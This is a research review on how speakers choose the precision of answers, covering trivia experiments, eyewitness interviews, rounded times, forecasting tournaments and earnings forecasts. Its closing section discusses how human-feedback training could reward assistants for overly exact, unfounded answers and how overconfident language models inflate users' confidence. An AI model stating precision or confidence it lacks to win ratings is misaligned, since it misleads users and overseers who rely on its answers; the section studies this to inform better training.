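| 2-shekel questions | 3*p* − 1 | 2*r* − 1 | *p* is more than two thirds of *r* |

With the larger reward, students chose the fine answer for 29% of questions instead of 19%. Goldsmith and colleagues estimated each student's confidence criterion by finding the threshold that best matched the student's choices. The criterion averaged 74% for the 2-shekel questions and 58% for the 5-shekel ones.

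A threshold on students' confidence in the fine answer accounted for about 90% of their choices. A threshold on the ratio between their confidence in the fine and coarse answers, which the utility model requires, accounted for 76%. Always predicting "coarse" would do as well, since students chose the coarse answer 76% of the time.

The students' choices were good but far from optimal. They would have earned an average of 14.6 shekels over all 40 questions, compared with 9.3 for always giving the coarse answer and 3.5 for always giving the fine one. But they gained almost nothing by adjusting to the payoffs. When Goldsmith and colleagues applied each payoff scheme to the answers students had chosen under the other one, the total was still 14.0 shekels.

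Students were too cautious on the 5-shekel questions. Their average confidence was 35% in fine answers and 60% in coarse ones, so by their own estimates the fine answer had the higher expected payoff on a typical question. A confidence criterion is easy to apply, but people may not adjust it enough when the rewards change.

They also allowed too little for the width of an answer when judging their confidence in it. At the same stated confidence, coarse answers were about 26 percentage points more likely to be correct than fine ones. In the second experiment, students were 77% confident on average in the fine answers they chose to give, but only 54% of those were correct. So even a speaker who strictly applies her confidence criterion will give many precise answers whose actual chance of being correct is too low to meet it.

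Choosing between two ready-made answers is unlike ordinary conversation, so Goldsmith and colleagues also asked five people to think aloud while answering ten of the questions however they liked. Some started with a best guess and widened it, going from "a bit over 40" to "between 40 and 45" for Kennedy's age. Others started with something broad, such as "I know he was young", and narrowed it. Either way, they seemed to want the most precise answer they could be reasonably sure of.

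A single confidence threshold can't explain why some of the five said "I don't know" when they could surely have given a very wide range with confidence.

### Adding a limit on coarseness

Under the satisficing model, someone who knows very little should give a very wide range. Ackerman and Goldsmith doubted that people do this, partly because Yaniv and Foster's participants fell so far short of 95% accuracy when asked for 95% intervals. They proposed that speakers also have an informativeness criterion, the coarsest answer they consider worth giving. Speakers set this criterion when they hear the question, before they look for an answer.

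Suppose a speaker's confidence criterion is 70%, and she thinks a range of more than ten years would be a silly answer to a question about Kennedy's age. If she is 85% sure of "43 to 47", that answer meets both criteria. Ackerman and Goldsmith call this state satisficing knowledge. Here the limit on coarseness doesn't change the answer she would give under the original model.

Another speaker with the same standards remembers only that Kennedy was young for a president. He is 25% sure of "43 to 47", 45% sure of "40 to 49", and 75% sure of "35 to 55". Whether he widens a best guess or narrows a safe range, he can't find an answer that spans ten years or less and that he is at least 70% sure of. Ackerman and Goldsmith call this unsatisficing knowledge.

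He could meet his confidence criterion by saying "35 to 55", or his informativeness criterion by saying "40 to 49". He could compromise on a range in between, which would meet neither. Or he could avoid the conflict by saying "I don't know".

Ackerman and Goldsmith expected people to prefer "I don't know" when it was available. When it wasn't, they expected people to give answers they were too unsure of, because listeners reward precision immediately but discover errors later, if at all.

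### Hard questions and moderate ones

To test this, Ackerman and Goldsmith needed questions on which the criteria would conflict. For each of 120 questions, three judges read six possible answers, ordered from precise to extremely coarse, and marked where they became unacceptably coarse. Another 18 students then answered the questions at several widths. From the results, Ackerman and Goldsmith chose 20 moderate questions, which most people could answer correctly within the acceptable width, and 20 hard ones, which most people could answer correctly only with an unacceptably wide range.

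In the first experiment, 24 students answered these 40 questions as if helping a friend, with an exact number or a range of any width. After each answer, they rated their confidence that it was correct. They then answered all the questions again with ranges of a fixed width, the widest that the judges had found acceptable.

People didn't widen their answers to the hard questions until they were about as sure of them as of the moderate ones, as they could have done if they had a single confidence criterion. They were 60% confident on the hard questions and 71% on the moderate ones, and the gap in correctness was larger, at 37% against 63%.

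Overconfidence explains part of the gap in correctness, because students overestimated their accuracy by 23 points on the hard questions and 8 points on the moderate ones. It can't explain why they gave answers to the hard questions that they themselves thought were less likely to be correct than their answers to the moderate ones.

A difference in average confidence isn't decisive, though, because someone who never answers when she is less than 60% confident will still have a higher average on questions she knows well. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore estimated each student's confidence criterion and counted the answers that fell below it.

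They used two methods to estimate each student's criterion. In one, they looked for a jump in how often the student gave answers as her confidence rose. If she rarely gave answers she was 50% or 60% sure of but often gave answers she was 70% sure of, her criterion was probably around 70%. The average estimate was 69%. By this method, 45% of answers to hard questions fell below the criterion, compared with 27% of answers to moderate ones.

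The other method compared each student's free answers with her answers at the fixed width. If she had freely chosen a wider answer that she was surer of, she must have found the fixed-width answer too doubtful, so her criterion was higher than her confidence in that answer. If she had freely chosen a narrower answer that she was less sure of, her criterion was lower than that confidence. The criteria estimated this way averaged 71%, and 56% of answers to hard questions and 35% of answers to easier ones fell below the criterion. Both methods show that people violated their criterion more often on hard questions, but their estimates of how often people did so differ considerably.

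#### Two checks

Ackerman and Goldsmith repeated the experiment with 24 other students who gave no confidence ratings in the free phase, to check whether the ratings themselves had caused the low-confidence answers. A student who expects to add "but I'm only 40% sure" may feel free to give a precise answer, as people do in conversation. The accuracy and width of the new students' answers were almost the same as those of the students who gave ratings.

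The hard questions might also have differed from the moderate ones in some way other than difficulty, so the next experiment used only hard questions. Its 24 students had already seen half of the answers in short texts that they rated for novelty. For example, one text mentioned that Africa had 53 countries, and a later question was how many countries Africa had. Each answer had appeared in the texts given to half of the students.

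| | Moderate questions | Hard questions | Answer seen beforehand | Answer not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the fixed width | 70% | 25% | 56% | 22% |
| Correct at a freely chosen width | 63% | 37% | 57% | 38% |
| Confidence at a freely chosen width | 71% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Answers below the estimated criterion | 27% | 45% | 25% | 45% |

The results were very similar, so the difference does seem to come from how much people know.

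#### Is there really a limit?

These experiments are strong evidence against a fixed confidence criterion, but they don't prove that people have a fixed limit on coarseness. A speaker who has neither threshold and just prefers narrower answers could behave in much the same way. For example, under the earlier scheme that rewards hits and penalises width, a forecaster whose standard deviation is two years does best by giving a range she is 90% sure of. On a harder question, where her standard deviation is five years, she does best with a range she is only 67% sure of.

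Yaniv and Foster's additive model can't explain the result in this way, because it implies equal confidence on hard and moderate questions.

Ackerman and Goldsmith compared their model only with the one-threshold version. The best evidence that people use thresholds, rather than trading off an answer's width against their confidence in it, is still the 2002 finding that people paid little attention to how much safer the coarse answer was.

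### What "don't know" means

In their last experiment, Ackerman and Goldsmith gave another 24 students the moderate and hard questions from their first experiment, but allowed them to respond "don't know" in the free phase. If people relied on a single confidence criterion, they shouldn't need this option, because they can always give a range wide enough to be sure of. Someone who doesn't know how many countries there are in Africa could say "between 5 and 200".

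Students nevertheless said "don't know" to about 38% of the questions, and more often to the hard ones. The less confident they were in their fixed-width answer to a question, the more likely they were to have said "don't know" to it when answering freely.

| | Hard, must answer | Hard, may say "don't know" | Moderate, must answer | Moderate, may say "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" responses | – | 45% | – | 30% |
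| Answers below the estimated criterion | 45% | 20% | 27% | 15% |
| Confidence in the answers given | 60% | 69% | 71% | 79% |
| Answers given that were correct | 37% | 39% | 63% | 65% |

Overall, the share of answers below the criterion fell from 35% to 17%, or from 52% to 32% using the other method of estimating criteria. This fits the idea that people use "don't know" to escape conflicting criteria.

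On this account, "I don't know" means that the speaker has no answer that is both likely enough to be correct and precise enough to be worth giving. She may still know enough to rule out many possibilities, so a listener who would be content with a rough answer can learn more by asking for one.

The last row of the table is less encouraging, because students declined to answer nearly half of the hard questions, yet the answers they gave were hardly more accurate than when they had to answer everything. Judging by their fixed-width answers, the two groups knew about the same amount. Students in the second group were more confident in the answers they gave, but on the hard questions their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 30 points. Saying "don't know" can improve accuracy only if people can tell which of their answers are weak, and on the hard questions they apparently couldn't tell very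 well.

Students could have declined to answer, so it is also puzzling that some of their answers still fell below the criterion. Some of these cases may be measurement error, especially since the estimates rest on few answers per person. Ackerman and Goldsmith suspect that others are real, because people dislike saying "I don't know" repeatedly. People are expected to know something about a topic, and after several refusals they may feel they owe the listener an answer. If so, their willingness to answer one question depends on how many they have already declined. Ackerman and Goldsmith didn't test this, but they note that it might explain why people who remember little, such as those tested after a long delay, sometimes accept weaker answers than people who remember more.

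### How coarse is too coarse?

The judges accepted wider ranges for some questions than for others, even among questions about dates. They accepted "1920–1950" but not "1900–1980" for the year Franklin Roosevelt was first elected US president. They accepted "1900–1910" but not "1900–1930" for the year David Ben-Gurion, later Israel's first prime minister, immigrated to what is now Israel.

The judges considered a range of thirty years good enough for the American president but not for the Israeli prime minister. They were Israeli, and every Israeli high-school student learns about Ben-Gurion. Ackerman and Goldsmith expect that American judges would have been stricter about Roosevelt.

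How wide a range is acceptable probably also depends on who is asking. An Israeli student might give a friend a thirty-year range for Roosevelt's election in casual conversation, but might be uncomfortable giving the same answer to an American acquaintance or a historian.

These examples suggest that an informativeness criterion reflects both how much precision the listener needs and how much the speaker thinks she ought to know, since a vague answer might embarrass her. An Israeli who asks about Ben-Gurion doesn't obviously need a more exact date than one who asks about Roosevelt, but a vague answer about Ben-Gurion makes the speaker look more ignorant.

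The limit also seems somewhat flexible. In the "don't know" experiment, the answers students gave to hard questions were typically about one and a half times as wide as the judges' limit, and those to moderate questions about three quarters as wide. Students may have had looser limits than the judges, or they may have given up some of both informativeness and confidence when the two conflicted. Ackerman and Goldsmith say that their results can't show which criterion people are more reluctant to violate.

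### Eyewitnesses

In these experiments, small groups of students at one university answered trivia questions with numerical answers to help an imagined friend. The computer showed separate boxes for the lower and upper bounds, which may have made ranges seem more natural than in conversation. Sauer and Hope, in *The effects of divided attention at study and reporting procedure*, similarly object that most research on grain size had used general-knowledge questions and artificial procedures with several phases.

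Eyewitness studies overcome some of these problems because they test memory for events, and many of the answers are words instead of numbers. For example, a witness can call a car "pale blue" or "light-coloured". Weber and Brewer extended the Haifa approach to such answers in 2008. Their participants also adjusted the grain of their reports, and coarse answers were more accurate than fine ones for both numbers and descriptions.

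Witnesses still tend to be too precise. Brewer, Vagadia and colleagues (2018), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, describe two experiments by McCallum, Brewer and Weber in which people chose between a fine and a coarse answer to each question. On 13% to 15% of occasions, they gave an incorrect fine answer when their coarse one was correct. They did this less often when they had an audience or faced a financial penalty for errors.

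Brewer and colleagues then compared ways of interviewing 219 people who had watched a video of a crime. Some people reported everything they could remember, with or without general prompts. Others answered a long list of specific questions and had to give both a coarse and a fine answer to each, such as "light" and "white" for the colour of a wall.

People in the open interviews hardly ever mentioned coarse details. Those who had to answer specific questions gave at least five times as many accurate details in total. Their coarse answers were not clearly less accurate than the few coarse details people volunteered in the open interviews, but their fine answers were substantially less accurate than the fine details given there.

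Brewer and colleagues point out that the size of this advantage depends on how many questions the interviewer asks. People may have left out the coarse details because they thought them too vague to be worth mentioning, as Ackerman and Goldsmith's model implies, or because they didn't think of them until a question reminded them.

If witnesses do withhold such details because they seem uninformative, they can easily misjudge what the police need. Even a description as vague as "light-coloured car" could help an officer search hours of security footage or rule out a suspect who always drives a dark one. The witness doesn't know what other evidence there is, so she is badly placed to decide whether a detail is too coarse to be useful.

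#### Telling witnesses to put accuracy first

A simple instruction can make people much more willing to give coarse answers. In *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism*, Maras, Norris and Brewer (2020) showed 30 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults a 36-second video of a bank robbery and asked them 20 questions about it. The two groups did about equally well on the measures described here.

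At first, participants answered at whatever grain they liked. Of all their answers, 94% were fine-grained and only 44% were correct. They then gave both a fine-grained and a coarse-grained answer to every question. Finally, they were told to choose one of the two, putting accuracy first and giving the coarse answer unless they were certain of the fine one. The share of fine-grained answers fell to 34%, and the share of correct answers rose to 56%.

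Even then, they would have been more accurate if they had always chosen the coarse answer. Maras and colleagues also caution that the instruction may not explain all of the improvement, because having to give coarse answers in the middle phase may have shown people that such answers were acceptable.

That would help explain why the witnesses' first answers were so much finer than those in the 2002 experiments, where students chose the fine answer for 24% to 41% of questions. The students only had to pick a coarse answer they were shown, while the witnesses had to think of giving one. People may give fewer coarse answers than is justified by their own criteria because a specific answer comes to mind first.

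Pressure to be specific also made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. When witnesses chose the grain themselves, about 90% of the answers they were completely sure of were correct. When they had to give a fine-grained answer to every question, the figure dropped to about 70%.

The effect of an audience is less clear. Participants who answered Maras and colleagues' questions face to face were more accurate than those who answered online (52% versus 41%), possibly because they tried harder to remember, but their answers were no coarser. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation* reports another experiment, in which witnesses watched a video of a burglary and answered 23 questions. Feedback that compared them with others did not change how they regulated their answers.

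Witnesses can also give coarse answers when identifying a person. In *The grain size lineup*, 384 people watched videos of mock crimes, and some of them then eliminated as many members of each lineup as they could. Leaving one person counted as a fine answer, and leaving several counted as a coarse one. There was some evidence that people chose the grain strategically. A witness who narrows a lineup to two people gives the police information that she would have to withhold or overstate if she could only pick one person or nobody.

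#### Coarser answers over time

People forget details sooner than the gist, so a witness who wants to stay accurate has to become vaguer as time passes. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a study by Fisher in which people recalled a filmed robbery either soon afterwards or 40 days later. Both groups made about the same number of statements, and about 90% of each group's statements were correct, but the later statements were coarser.

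In *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005) examined this process in two further experiments. As in the 2002 experiments, people tended to give coarse answers when they had little confidence in finer ones. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* (2022) raises the possibility that a witness who would once have said "green sport jacket" may later say only "jacket". Someone who counted her statements or checked how many were true might not notice that she had forgotten anything.

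Fisher's witnesses were far more accurate after 40 days than Maras and colleagues' participants were within the same session. The comparison is rough because the films and questions differed, but Fisher's witnesses could choose what to talk about and how precisely to describe it. Maras and colleagues told their participants not to say "don't know", so they had to answer even when they had noticed nothing. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) argue that investigators should treat vague answers and admissions of ignorance as useful evidence of how much a witness knows. Interviewers lose that evidence if they insist on a specific answer to every question.

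## Field evidence on rounding, purpose and forecasting

The people in the experiments so far were mostly unsure of the answer, which could explain why their answers were coarse. But people also give coarse answers when they could easily be exact. Someone whose watch shows 3:08 will often tell a stranger that it's 3:10.

### Telling strangers the time

Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, describe three experiments in which an experimenter asked people in public places in France for the time. The experimenter didn't look at anyone's watch and so couldn't tell whether a particular person had rounded. But only one minute in five is a multiple of five, so 20% of answers should be multiples of five if nobody rounds. The share of people who round is therefore

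$$\frac{\text{percentage of answers that are multiples of five} - 20}{80}$$

| Request | Watch | Multiples of five | Estimated share who round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (students) | analogue | 98% | 97% |
| Plain request (students) | digital | 66% | 57% |
| Plain request (shoppers) | analogue | 96% | 94% |
| "My watch is going wrong" (shoppers) | analogue | 60% | 49% |
| Appointment 16 to 30 minutes away | analogue | 98% | 97% |
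| Appointment 0 to 14 minutes away | analogue | 80% | 75% |

An analogue watch marks at most every fifth minute, so people who use one may round the time out of laziness. A digital watch shows the exact minute, so rounding takes an extra step, but more than half of the students with digital watches still rounded.

People might have rounded the time because they didn't trust their watches to the minute. The second experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, even though everyone in it wore an analogue watch. When the experimenter held up a watch and said it was going wrong, the share of people who rounded fell from 94% to 49%. This can't have made their own watches more reliable, so about 45% of them were able and willing to give the exact minute, but only if they saw that the asker needed it.

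In the third experiment, the asker mentioned an appointment but didn't ask for an exact time. If it is 3:08 and the appointment is at 3:30, an answer of "3:10" makes little difference. If it is 3:28 and he hears "3:30", he will think he has no time left when he has two minutes. People rounded less when the appointment was near, which suggests that some of them worked out what he needed in the few seconds before they answered. This result is less secure than the other two. Only 12 of the 59 people asked close to the appointment and 1 of the 40 asked earlier gave an answer that wasn't a multiple of five, and van der Henst and colleagues left out 17 answers that were hard to classify.

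Gibbs and Bryant (2008), in *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions*, ran four more experiments on how people answer questions about the time. They also looked at pauses, hesitations such as "um", and words such as "almost" in "It is almost 3". They argue that speakers use these to help the listener easily see that a rounded answer will do. But a pause may just be the time it takes to read a watch and round the result, so it is weaker evidence of what speakers intend than the way their answers change with the asker's needs.

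#### What rounding adds to the models

Most of the models in earlier sections can't explain why someone who can see that it is 3:08 says "3:10". Under both Yaniv and Foster's additive model and Goldsmith and colleagues' satisficing model, a speaker who is certain should be as exact as possible. In both models, more detail always helps the listener, which conflicts with the part of Grice's maxim of quantity that tells speakers to give no more information than is needed.

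Van der Henst and colleagues explain rounding with relevance theory, according to which a good answer lets listeners draw the conclusions they care about with as little effort as possible. "3:10" is easier to take in than "3:08", and for most purposes it leads to the same conclusions. Dorst and Mandelkern's model of guessing could accommodate this if the real question is which five-minute mark is nearest, because "3:10" answers that question completely.

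The experiments show that speakers choose a coarser grain than their knowledge allows, but they don't show that speakers are willing to give an incorrect answer. Van der Henst and colleagues go further and conclude that relevance matters more to speakers than strict truthfulness. That conclusion requires "3:10" to mean exactly ten minutes past three, which the speaker knows is false. Most people would take it to mean "3:10, to the nearest five minutes", so her answer is correct but coarse.

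They do show that a coarse answer isn't always a sign of ignorance. Grice's traveller could infer ignorance from "somewhere in the South of France" because his companion knew he was planning a route. Someone who hears "3:10" can't infer that the speaker doesn't know the exact minute, because the listener hasn't given the speaker a reason to mention it. So before taking a coarse answer as a sign of doubt, a listener should consider whether the speaker knew that a more precise one was needed.

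It would have been hard to separate the asker's need for precision from the answerer's doubt this cleanly with trivia questions. The stranger in the street seemed to have an appointment, and anyone with a watch could tell him the time accurately. Ackerman and Goldsmith's judges accepted wider ranges for some questions than for others, but they were judging answers for an imaginary friend who had no practical need for them.

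### What coarse probabilities cost

Rounding does little harm if the speaker judges the listener's needs correctly. But before President Kennedy authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, his Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro's government. They wrote to him only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

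Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use this case to introduce a study of how much such vagueness reduces accuracy. They analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The 380 questions concerned events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. Forecasters gave percentages for events that would either happen or not, so only the grain of their stated confidence varies.

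Friedman and colleagues replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a broader category. With three equal categories, matching "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. With two, every forecast above 50% became 75%, which is about as much as an analyst conveys by writing "we judge that". They also tried two seven-category scales, one with equal categories and the other the official US intelligence scale from 2015, which has narrow categories at the two ends.

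They compared the original and rounded forecasts by their Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table gives the median increase in the score across questions.

| Forecasters | Seven categories (official) | Seven categories (equal) | Three categories | Two categories |
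|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4% | 10% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10% | 55% | 142% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7% | 22% |

("Superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers each year.)

Two or three categories discard a lot of information, even when the forecasters are untrained. With seven categories, most forecasters lose very little. The official scale's losses are statistically significant but small, with an increase of 0.9% in the Brier score. The best forecasters lose the most, so an organisation with a coarse scale discards information mainly from its most reliable people.

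#### Why good forecasters lose more

The very large percentages for superforecasters are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose events that a forecaster considers *p* likely do happen a share *p* of the time. Her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). If someone rounds her forecast to *r*, it becomes

$$p(1-p) + (p-r)^2$$

Rounding 70% to 75% raises her expected score by about 1%, from 0.21 to 0.2125. Rounding 98% to 75% nearly quadruples it, from 0.0196 to 0.0725. Superforecasters already had low scores, so a modest absolute loss was a large percentage loss. With two categories, their average loss was 562%, far above the median of 142%, presumably because their original scores on some questions were close to zero.

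The formula may also explain why superforecasters lose less accuracy with the official scale than with seven equal categories. Equal categories turn both 88% and 99% into about 93%, while the official scale has a separate category for near certainty. Friedman and colleagues point out that the official scale therefore has wider categories for "likely" and "unlikely", which makes most individual forecasts worse even though the average loss is smaller.

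Rounding can also help an overconfident forecaster. If she says 98% and is right only 90% of the time, changing her forecast to 93% improves her expected score. Friedman and colleagues found some evidence of this when they rounded forecasts below 14% or above 86% to the middle of those categories. The median score for all forecasters improved slightly, although the mean got worse. On a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, both the median and the mean improved. Rounding made superforecasters' extreme forecasts much worse on both scores, so superforecasters could evidently tell a 2% chance from a 10% one.

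Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories each person could use before further precision stopped making a reliable difference. The average superforecaster could use about 11. From their regressions, they estimated that a typical man outside that group could use between three and four. An hour of training in probability added about 0.65 of a category and working in a team added about 0.5. Both effects are credible because the organisers assigned people at random. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for overall accuracy. People who had answered more questions could use more categories, but this is partly a statistical artefact, because small losses from rounding are easier to detect in a larger set of forecasts.

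#### What the rounding exercise leaves out

The tournament's forecasters gave numbers, not phrases such as "likely" or "we judge that". Friedman and colleagues rounded those numbers themselves and assumed that a listener would take each phrase to mean the middle of its category. On that assumption, the two-category scale would have turned the Joint Chiefs' 30% into 25%, and Kennedy would have been hardly any worse informed. But he mistakenly read the Joint Chiefs' phrase as favourable. Vague words could therefore do much more harm than the table suggests when speaker and listener don't share a scale.

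The forecasts also had short horizons, averaging 76 days, and the forecasters were volunteers. Friedman and colleagues found no sign that the benefits of precision came only from easy, last-minute forecasts, but they had no data on events several years away.

When forecasters could choose their own level of precision, they chose an intermediate grain. About half of their forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points, and another quarter were other multiples of five. This is finer than the seven-category scales, and it was probably fine enough for most of the forecasters.

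### Earnings forecasts

The tournament rewarded forecasters only for accuracy, but forecasters in financial markets also have reputations and share prices to protect. Company managers and stock analysts publish forecasts of earnings per share (a company's profit divided by its number of shares), and they can give a range, a round figure such as $1.50 or an exact one such as $1.53.

Linda Smith Bamber and two colleagues studied 3,265 single-figure earnings forecasts that managers made between 1996 and 2004 (reported in HKUST, 2011). Multiples of five cents made up 47% of these forecasts and 51% of analysts' forecasts, compared with 20% of the earnings that companies later reported. By the same arithmetic as for the watches, about 34% of managers' forecasts and 38% of analysts' were rounded.

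Some of this rounding resembles telling a stranger the time, since analysts round more when the last penny matters less (Dechow and You 2012, *Analysts' motives for rounding EPS forecasts*). But Dechow and You also found that incentives affect how often analysts round, which they link to analysts putting less effort into companies that bring in less business. Managers' rounded forecasts were also less accurate and too optimistic, so investors can learn something about a forecast's quality from its rounding, unlike a stranger who hears a rounded time read off a watch.

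Athanasakou and Simpson, in *Investor attention to rounding as a salient forecast feature*, document a weaker market response to analysts' rounded forecasts, which suggests that investors notice rounding. This doesn't necessarily mean that investors like precision for its own sake, since a less accurate forecast deserves a weaker response.

#### Precision that suits the speaker

Managers appear to vary the precision of their forecasts to take advantage of how investors respond. *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* starts from the finding that markets react less to vague forecasts from managers than to precise ones. A manager about to sell her own shares would therefore benefit from being precise about good news and vague about bad news. Before insiders sold shares, managers' good news was indeed more precise than usual and their bad news less precise. The pattern was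 reversed before insiders bought shares. Differences in knowledge can't easily explain this, because there is no obvious reason why managers would understand good news better before selling and bad news better before buying.

In *Pseudo-Precision?*, Hayward and Fitza (2017) argue that managers also use precise forecasts to project authority after a setback. According to the finance publication CFO, managers narrowed their forecast ranges by nearly two cents after a quarter in which their company's returns were below the industry's, and by about four cents, half the average width, after a merger or acquisition that investors disliked. Hayward and Fitza also found that more precise forecasts raised the share price on the day of the announcement, so managers had something to gain from them.

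Unlike trivia experiments, these data involve real money and careers, but they include only what managers announced, not what they believed. A manager who gives a narrow range after a bad quarter may be claiming more certainty than she has, or she may have gone through the accounts more carefully and have better grounds for it. One could distinguish the two by checking how often the ranges contained the actual earnings. If the narrow ranges after setbacks did so less often than other ranges, the managers were probably claiming more certainty than they had.

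Managers take some account of uncertainty. *The Roles That Forecast Surprise and Forecast Error Play in Determining Management* examines 16,872 management forecasts from 1995 to 2004 and finds that they were less precise when the news was more surprising.

Managers who forecast a single figure may not be claiming precision. *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts* (2023) reports that managers often give single figures even when analysts disagree widely about a company's earnings. It also describes a survey in which sophisticated investors overwhelmingly considered a range more informative and more credible than a single figure for a hypothetical company. A range shows investors how far off the forecast might be. The usual measure of informativeness omits this because it considers only width, so it would rate the single figure higher.

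#### An experiment with exact and round figures

In field data, the analysts who give exact figures may also be better informed. The experiment in *Analysts’ EPS Forecasts* separates the effect of exact figures from that of better information by changing only the report that people read. Ninety-two people recruited online played the part of shareholders in a fictitious company. Some read an earnings forecast of $10.00 and others read one of $10.11, and the report described the forecast as either highly certain or highly uncertain. They rated how strongly they agreed that the forecast was reliable, from −7 to +7.

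| Forecast | Report says certainty is high | Report says certainty is low |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| $10.11 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The warning lowered the round forecast's rating by about two points and barely changed the exact forecast's rating. The paper's explanation is that an exact figure makes the analyst look competent, so readers don't consider the warning. If so, a speaker can't always make up for a needlessly exact number by adding that she isn't sure of it.

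The evidence for this is thin, though. A standard test of whether the warning mattered more for the round figure than for the exact one was not significant (p = 0.14), and the paper relies on a different test designed around its prediction. Participants also did not rate exact forecasts significantly higher overall, and only two thirds could say whether their forecast had been round or exact. The result also fits poorly with Teigen and colleagues' flood experiment, in which a stated probability largely removed the advantage of a narrow range. One possible reason for the difference is that readers are more likely to notice "50%" or "90%" than a sentence about low certainty.

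## What users and raters reward in an assistant's answers

Developers train assistants directly on people's reactions to answers, whereas listeners' reactions shape human speakers only loosely. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If raters share the preference for narrow answers described in earlier sections, the assistant could learn it.

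Suppose an assistant could answer a question with "1931", which has a 30% chance of being correct, or "the 1930s", which has an 85% chance. A rater who doesn't check the answers picks "1931" because it is more specific. A rater who checks picks "1931" only if it is correct. On these assumptions, "1931" wins most comparisons unless raters check more than 71% of them. A reward model trained on these comparisons gives exact years high scores, so training pushes the assistant to supply one whether or not it has grounds for it. Human speakers have a similar incentive when listeners seldom learn the truth.

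There is direct evidence that raters overlook errors in assertive text and that reward models score confident wording higher. But the assumption that raters who can't check an answer prefer "1931" to "the 1930s" rests mostly on experiments with human advisers. Nobody seems to have traced a preference for more precise answers from raters to a trained assistant.

### How users respond to ranges

Most experiments with users measure reliance, meaning how much people act on an AI's answer. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) asked 80 Americans to estimate the prices of 12 houses, showed them an AI's price range for each, and let them revise their estimates. A participant who first estimated $300,000, saw a range centred on $400,000 and revised to $380,000 would have moved 80% of the way to the AI's midpoint.

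The narrowest ranges extended 3% to either side of the midpoint, and the widest extended 90%. When a person's first estimate was outside the range, the fitted model implies that she moved about 87% of the way for the narrowest ranges and 57% or less for the widest. When her first estimate was inside the range, she moved only about 30% of the way, and the width made little difference.

People were right to discount the wide ranges, because the experimenters had put the midpoints of those ranges further from the true price. A range of plus or minus 40% had a midpoint off by 30%. In a second experiment, 80 other people moved on average 88% of the way toward the AI's advice when its uncertainty was lowest and 18% when it was highest. They ignored the advice entirely in at least half of the most uncertain cases.

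Holstein and colleagues had no group that saw a single price, so their results can't show whether people would have relied more on a point answer. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) included a group that wasn't told how uncertain the AI was. The study's 240 participants predicted health insurance costs. Those who were told about the uncertainty relied on the AI less, but they were modestly more satisfied with it and found it more useful. Training an assistant on users' satisfaction could therefore encourage it to state its uncertainty, even if counting how often users follow its advice would favor leaving the uncertainty out.

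The drop in reliance conflicts with Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people follow human advice at least as much when it comes with a confidence interval. The tasks differed too much to tell whether uncertainty lowers people's reliance on an AI more than on a person. Ranges don't always reduce reliance on AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict another price. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value did not. The effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key features of the house.

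Few of these studies isolate the effect of giving a coarser answer. In the house-price experiments, wider ranges also had worse midpoints, so people may have been responding to a less plausible price as well as to a wider range. A cleaner test would hold the assistant's knowledge fixed and vary only the reply: "1931", "1931, but I'm not sure", "the 1930s" or "I don't know". Only half of the participants would learn the truth before rating the reply.

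### How users respond to stated confidence

Adding a probability or a hedge to an answer changes its stated confidence but not its grain size. Whether a probability helps seems to depend on how well calibrated it is. In an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%.

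*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports less encouraging results from a study with 1,364 participants. People who saw a language model's answer were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its stated confidence were right 70% of the time. The stated confidence mainly raised people's own average confidence, from 78% to 85%. An overconfident model can therefore make users overconfident without helping them decide.

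People can also pick up caution from an AI. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show a cancerous type. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and later worked without it. During practice, one group saw only the AI's category for each cell, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw probabilities that were too cautious given the AI's accuracy.

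Only the third group became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. The participants had started out overconfident, and the well-calibrated AI was nearly certain most of the time, so it didn't show them how to be less confident. The third group mostly learned to be less extreme in general, with little sign that they became better than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

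#### Hedges and abstention

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to Holstein and colleagues' summary, reliance fell and performance improved when the model showed its uncertainty. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. Hedges can make people warier of an assistant in general without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

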